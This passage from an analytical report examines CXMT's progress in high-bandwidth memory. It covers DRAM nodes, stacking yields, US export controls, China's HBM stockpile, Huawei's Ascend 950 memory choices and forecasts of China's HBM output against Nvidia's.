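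The definition determines which factories face the strictest controls on equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added manufacturing tools to the controlled list and extended US jurisdiction over some tools made abroad with American technology. Earlier rules also restrict Americans' support for advanced-node production in China. Under the first definition, a supplier could have argued that a factory making only G4 chips was outside these end-use controls, but the wider definition removes that argument. CXMT therefore gains no easier access to equipment by staying on G4, so these thresholds give it no reason to delay the move to G5.

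## What does the gap mean for China's high-bandwidth memory?

An HBM stack has eight or more DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes signals to and from the AI processor. CXMT has to make suitable DRAM dies and then join them without ruining too many. The size of its memory cells matters much more for making the dies than for joining them, so teardowns of ordinary DRAM are only a partial guide to China's HBM supply.

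### The DRAM node

HBM makers usually choose a DRAM node that they have already proved in ordinary memory, so HBM does not always need the newest one.

| HBM generation | DRAM node at the leaders | Closest CXMT process |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E and HBM3 | 1y and 1z | G4 |
| HBM3E | 1a and 1b | G5 |
| HBM4 | 1b (SK hynix), 1c (Samsung) | G5 for 1b, none for 1c |

*Mapping China's HBM Advances* (Wang, spring 2025) is the source for the nodes up to HBM3E. SK hynix says it chose 1b for HBM4 to minimise risk in mass production. Samsung made the bolder choice of 1c, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics begins HBM4 shipping for 1st time* (2026).

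Wang argued that CXMT's existing process, G4, was good enough for HBM3 because it matched a node that the leaders had used for it. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, by Zakaria, reached the same conclusion later that year. CXMT has since delivered 16 nm HBM3 samples made on this process to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, according to Han and Li in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. G5 should be good enough for HBM3E even if it matches only the 1a node, which is what Wang and colleagues expected three months before its launch.

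A company can build a given generation of HBM on an older node, but each stack will be more expensive or less capable. A 24-gigabyte stack, for example, can be made from eight 24-gigabit dies. At G4's cell size, the cells of one such die would cover about 52 mm², compared with 32 mm² at SK hynix's 1b and about 33 mm² at the size estimated for G5. A larger die takes up more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect. CXMT could instead keep the die small by storing only 16 gigabits on it, but it would then need twelve dies to reach 24 gigabytes.

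Older nodes also tend to use more power, which is a particular problem in a stack because the inner dies don't shed heat easily. Zakaria reports that Micron's move from 1b to 1c cut power use by 20% and raised speed by 15%.

A better DRAM node would not by itself close the gap in HBM4, because the base die limits the bandwidth of the whole stack. Samsung and SK hynix now make that die with a logic process, the kind used for processors, while Micron still uses its 1b DRAM process. According to Zakaria, Micron's HBM4 reaches about 9 gigabits per second per pin, while SK hynix's and Samsung's exceeds 10. CXMT could follow Micron or use an older 12 nm logic process, but either way its HBM4 would probably be slower. Zakaria expects HBM4E to be harder still for CXMT, because even Micron is switching to an advanced logic base die for that generation.

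### Joining the layers

To prepare DRAM for stacking, the factory etches holes 3 to 5 µm wide in the wafer and fills them with copper to form the through-silicon vias (TSVs). It then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the wafer down to about 50 µm, so thin that the dies can warp or crack. Finally, it cuts out the dies and bonds them one above another.

Samsung and Micron lay a film between the dies and bond them one at a time with heat and pressure, a method called TC-NCF. SK hynix uses MR-MUF, which heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a liquid that hardens. Zakaria considers MR-MUF faster and better at removing heat, but worse at controlling warping. Zakaria also reports that CXMT is adopting it, though Wang and colleagues consider CXMT's choice uncertain. SK hynix spent years developing its filling material with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies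 it exclusively, so CXMT needs another supplier and time to adapt the material to its process.

Equipment is probably a smaller obstacle in bonding than in lithography. Zakaria writes that export controls do not cover bonding machines for HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the controls do cover some advanced bonding machines, but that CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost.

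The harder problem is that losses compound with each layer. If each layer succeeds 90% of the time, all eight layers succeed in 43% of stacks (0.9⁸). At 99% per layer, 92% of stacks work.

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

The calculation assumes that faults occur independently in each layer, and it excludes failures in the base die. It still shows why needing twelve layers instead of eight is costly for a company that has not mastered bonding.

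Makers also have to test the dies before stacking them. In Wang and colleagues' model of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, 35% of DRAM dies pass their tests on the wafer and 70% of stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If CXMT stacked the same dies untested, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight good dies.

In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT loses more at the die stage than in stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Raising the assembly yield from 70% to 90% would lift the overall yield to 32%, while raising the die yield from 35% to 70% would lift it to 49%. They attribute the low die yield to HBM dies being larger and having to meet stricter performance requirements. A process that works well for DDR5 can therefore still produce too few usable HBM dies.

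### CXMT's HBM in late 2026

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported on 31 August 2026 that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to Reuters' summary, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026), CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, and the Chinese chip designers T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors.

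Two months later, CXMT had apparently still not started production. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on 28 October that CXMT had sent samples and expected to begin limited production within two months.

The two accounts probably describe different stages. CXMT had to make some HBM3E to supply samples, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls the August activity "risk production", meaning early runs a maker starts before fully proving the process. The limited production in the October report would be the next stage, followed by larger volumes in 2027. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and CXMT has confirmed neither.

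The October report puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Wang and colleagues had modelled a 25% yield in June, but for the simpler HBM3. Reuters does not separate losses in the dies from losses in stacking.

If both companies' yields cover the whole process, SK hynix gets 2.8 times as many working stacks as CXMT from the same number of dies. SK hynix's denser node widens the difference. If CXMT makes its HBM on G4, SK hynix uses 1b, and the density gap between their DDR5 chips carries over to HBM, SK hynix would get about five times as much working memory from each wafer. CXMT therefore has more to gain from better yields than from a newer node. Matching SK hynix's yield while staying on G4 would reduce the gap to 1.8 times, while moving to G5 at an unchanged yield would reduce it to a little over three times.

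CXMT's HBM3E may also perform worse than its name suggests. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to improve yields.

Estimates of CXMT's lag depend on whether they are based on product generations, mass-production dates or production technology. Samsung and SK hynix now make HBM4, so CXMT is nominally one generation behind. According to *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026), SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. If CXMT reaches volume production in 2027, it will be about three years behind SK hynix. The same article estimates the lag in production technology at three to five years.

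In 2025, Wang estimated a gap of three to four years. The longer figure assumed that CXMT would make HBM3 in 2026. If its HBM3E performs like HBM3, four years is the better estimate. The product would still be useful, because HBM3E brought in most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint data in the October Reuters report.

### Export controls and the stockpile

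CXMT has customers for expensive, low-yield HBM because the United States restricts the alternatives. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Patel and colleagues say the controls cover anything more advanced than HBM2E, while Wang and colleagues say they include HBM2E. Chinese buyers then rushed to stockpile HBM, largely HBM2E, which fits Wang and colleagues' account, since buyers would have had little reason to hurry if they could have kept buying it.

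Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The total was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, which use eight stacks each.

Chinese AI chips can contain foreign memory, so selling them doesn't show that China can make the memory they use. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Wang identifies the memory as HBM2E.

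Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Some HBM still reaches China through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters. Epoch AI estimates how much arrives this way from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

### Huawei's way around HBM

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. Huawei presents the memory as its own design and has not said who makes it. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes but only 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C.

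Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR. It cites the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. Epoch AI does not rule out a custom design that combines features of LPDDR and HBM.

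The 950PR is mainly used for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes a prompt before answering. Prefill needs a lot of computation but relatively little memory bandwidth. Generating the answer needs more bandwidth because the chip must repeatedly read the model's data from memory, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

This division of labour suits CXMT. A 950PR needs the equivalent of 64 ordinary 16-gigabit dies, so the 750,000 units that Huawei reportedly plans for 2026 would need 48 million dies. If each were the size of G4's DDR5 die and 85% of the dies made worked, this would take about 54,000 wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so the order would use roughly six days of its capacity.

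### How much HBM can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

| Chip | Assumed source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The estimate of 240,000 assumes that Huawei ships a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. If each chip had 144 gigabytes, the same amount of memory would be enough for 160,000.

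The model starts from the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the study by Wang and colleagues, puts this at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so most of the chips completed in 2026 come from wafers started when CXMT's allocation was far below 30,000 a month. In the model, XMC adds a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Huawei receives all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's, with its share of CXMT's output falling to 65% by 2028.

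In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is similar, but it is for the 950DT, which needs only four stacks, so it implies slightly under 1 million stacks, about half as many. The two estimates are also not independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis.

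Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei by 2028, down from 73 times, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. Much of this change comes from CXMT allocating more wafers to HBM. If its allocation rises steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, CXMT will use about six and a half times as many wafers for its 2028 output as for its 2026 output. Because Nvidia's supply is also growing, the forecast also depends on CXMT getting more usable memory from each wafer.

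Better yields would provide some of that gain. Raising them from 20% to 30%, the two ends of the reported range, would increase output by half with no extra wafers. The DRAM node also affects how many gigabytes fit on a wafer, and CXMT claims that G5 fits at least 50% more dies per wafer than G4. Together, the two gains would multiply output by 2.25, if the new process did not lower yields.

With more memory, China would close the gap in computing power more slowly than the gap in memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to about 9 times. Nvidia's lead in total computing power would therefore fall only from nearly 200 times to about 100 times.

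### Could CXMT move faster?

CXMT can now afford to make HBM at a low yield. Wang and colleagues report that the company had revenue of $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about 70%. But the DRAM boom also makes HBM less attractive, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM produces more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at higher margins. CXMT's listing prospectus includes no dedicated HBM project. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to push the company towards HBM anyway.

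Custom designs could make up for some of the technical lag. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop non-standard HBM that closes the bandwidth gap. A wider connection to the processor, for example, could carry as much data with slower pins, but it would not improve the yield of dies or stacks. Huawei also hopes to eventually bond memory directly onto its processors, but Epoch AI does not expect the Ascend line to have even stacked processor dies before 2030.

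CXMT has already beaten a 2025 forecast by Wang, who considered it unlikely that the company would bring HBM3E to market by 2026. It now has samples with customers and plans limited production before the year ends. Volume could also grow faster than projected. SemiAnalysis's figure of 30,000 HBM wafers a month is less than 9% of the total capacity it expects CXMT to have at the end of 2026, and doubling that allocation would take a similar share of capacity away from ordinary DRAM. But CXMT would also need more equipment for TSVs and stacking, and at current yields it would discard most of the HBM it made.
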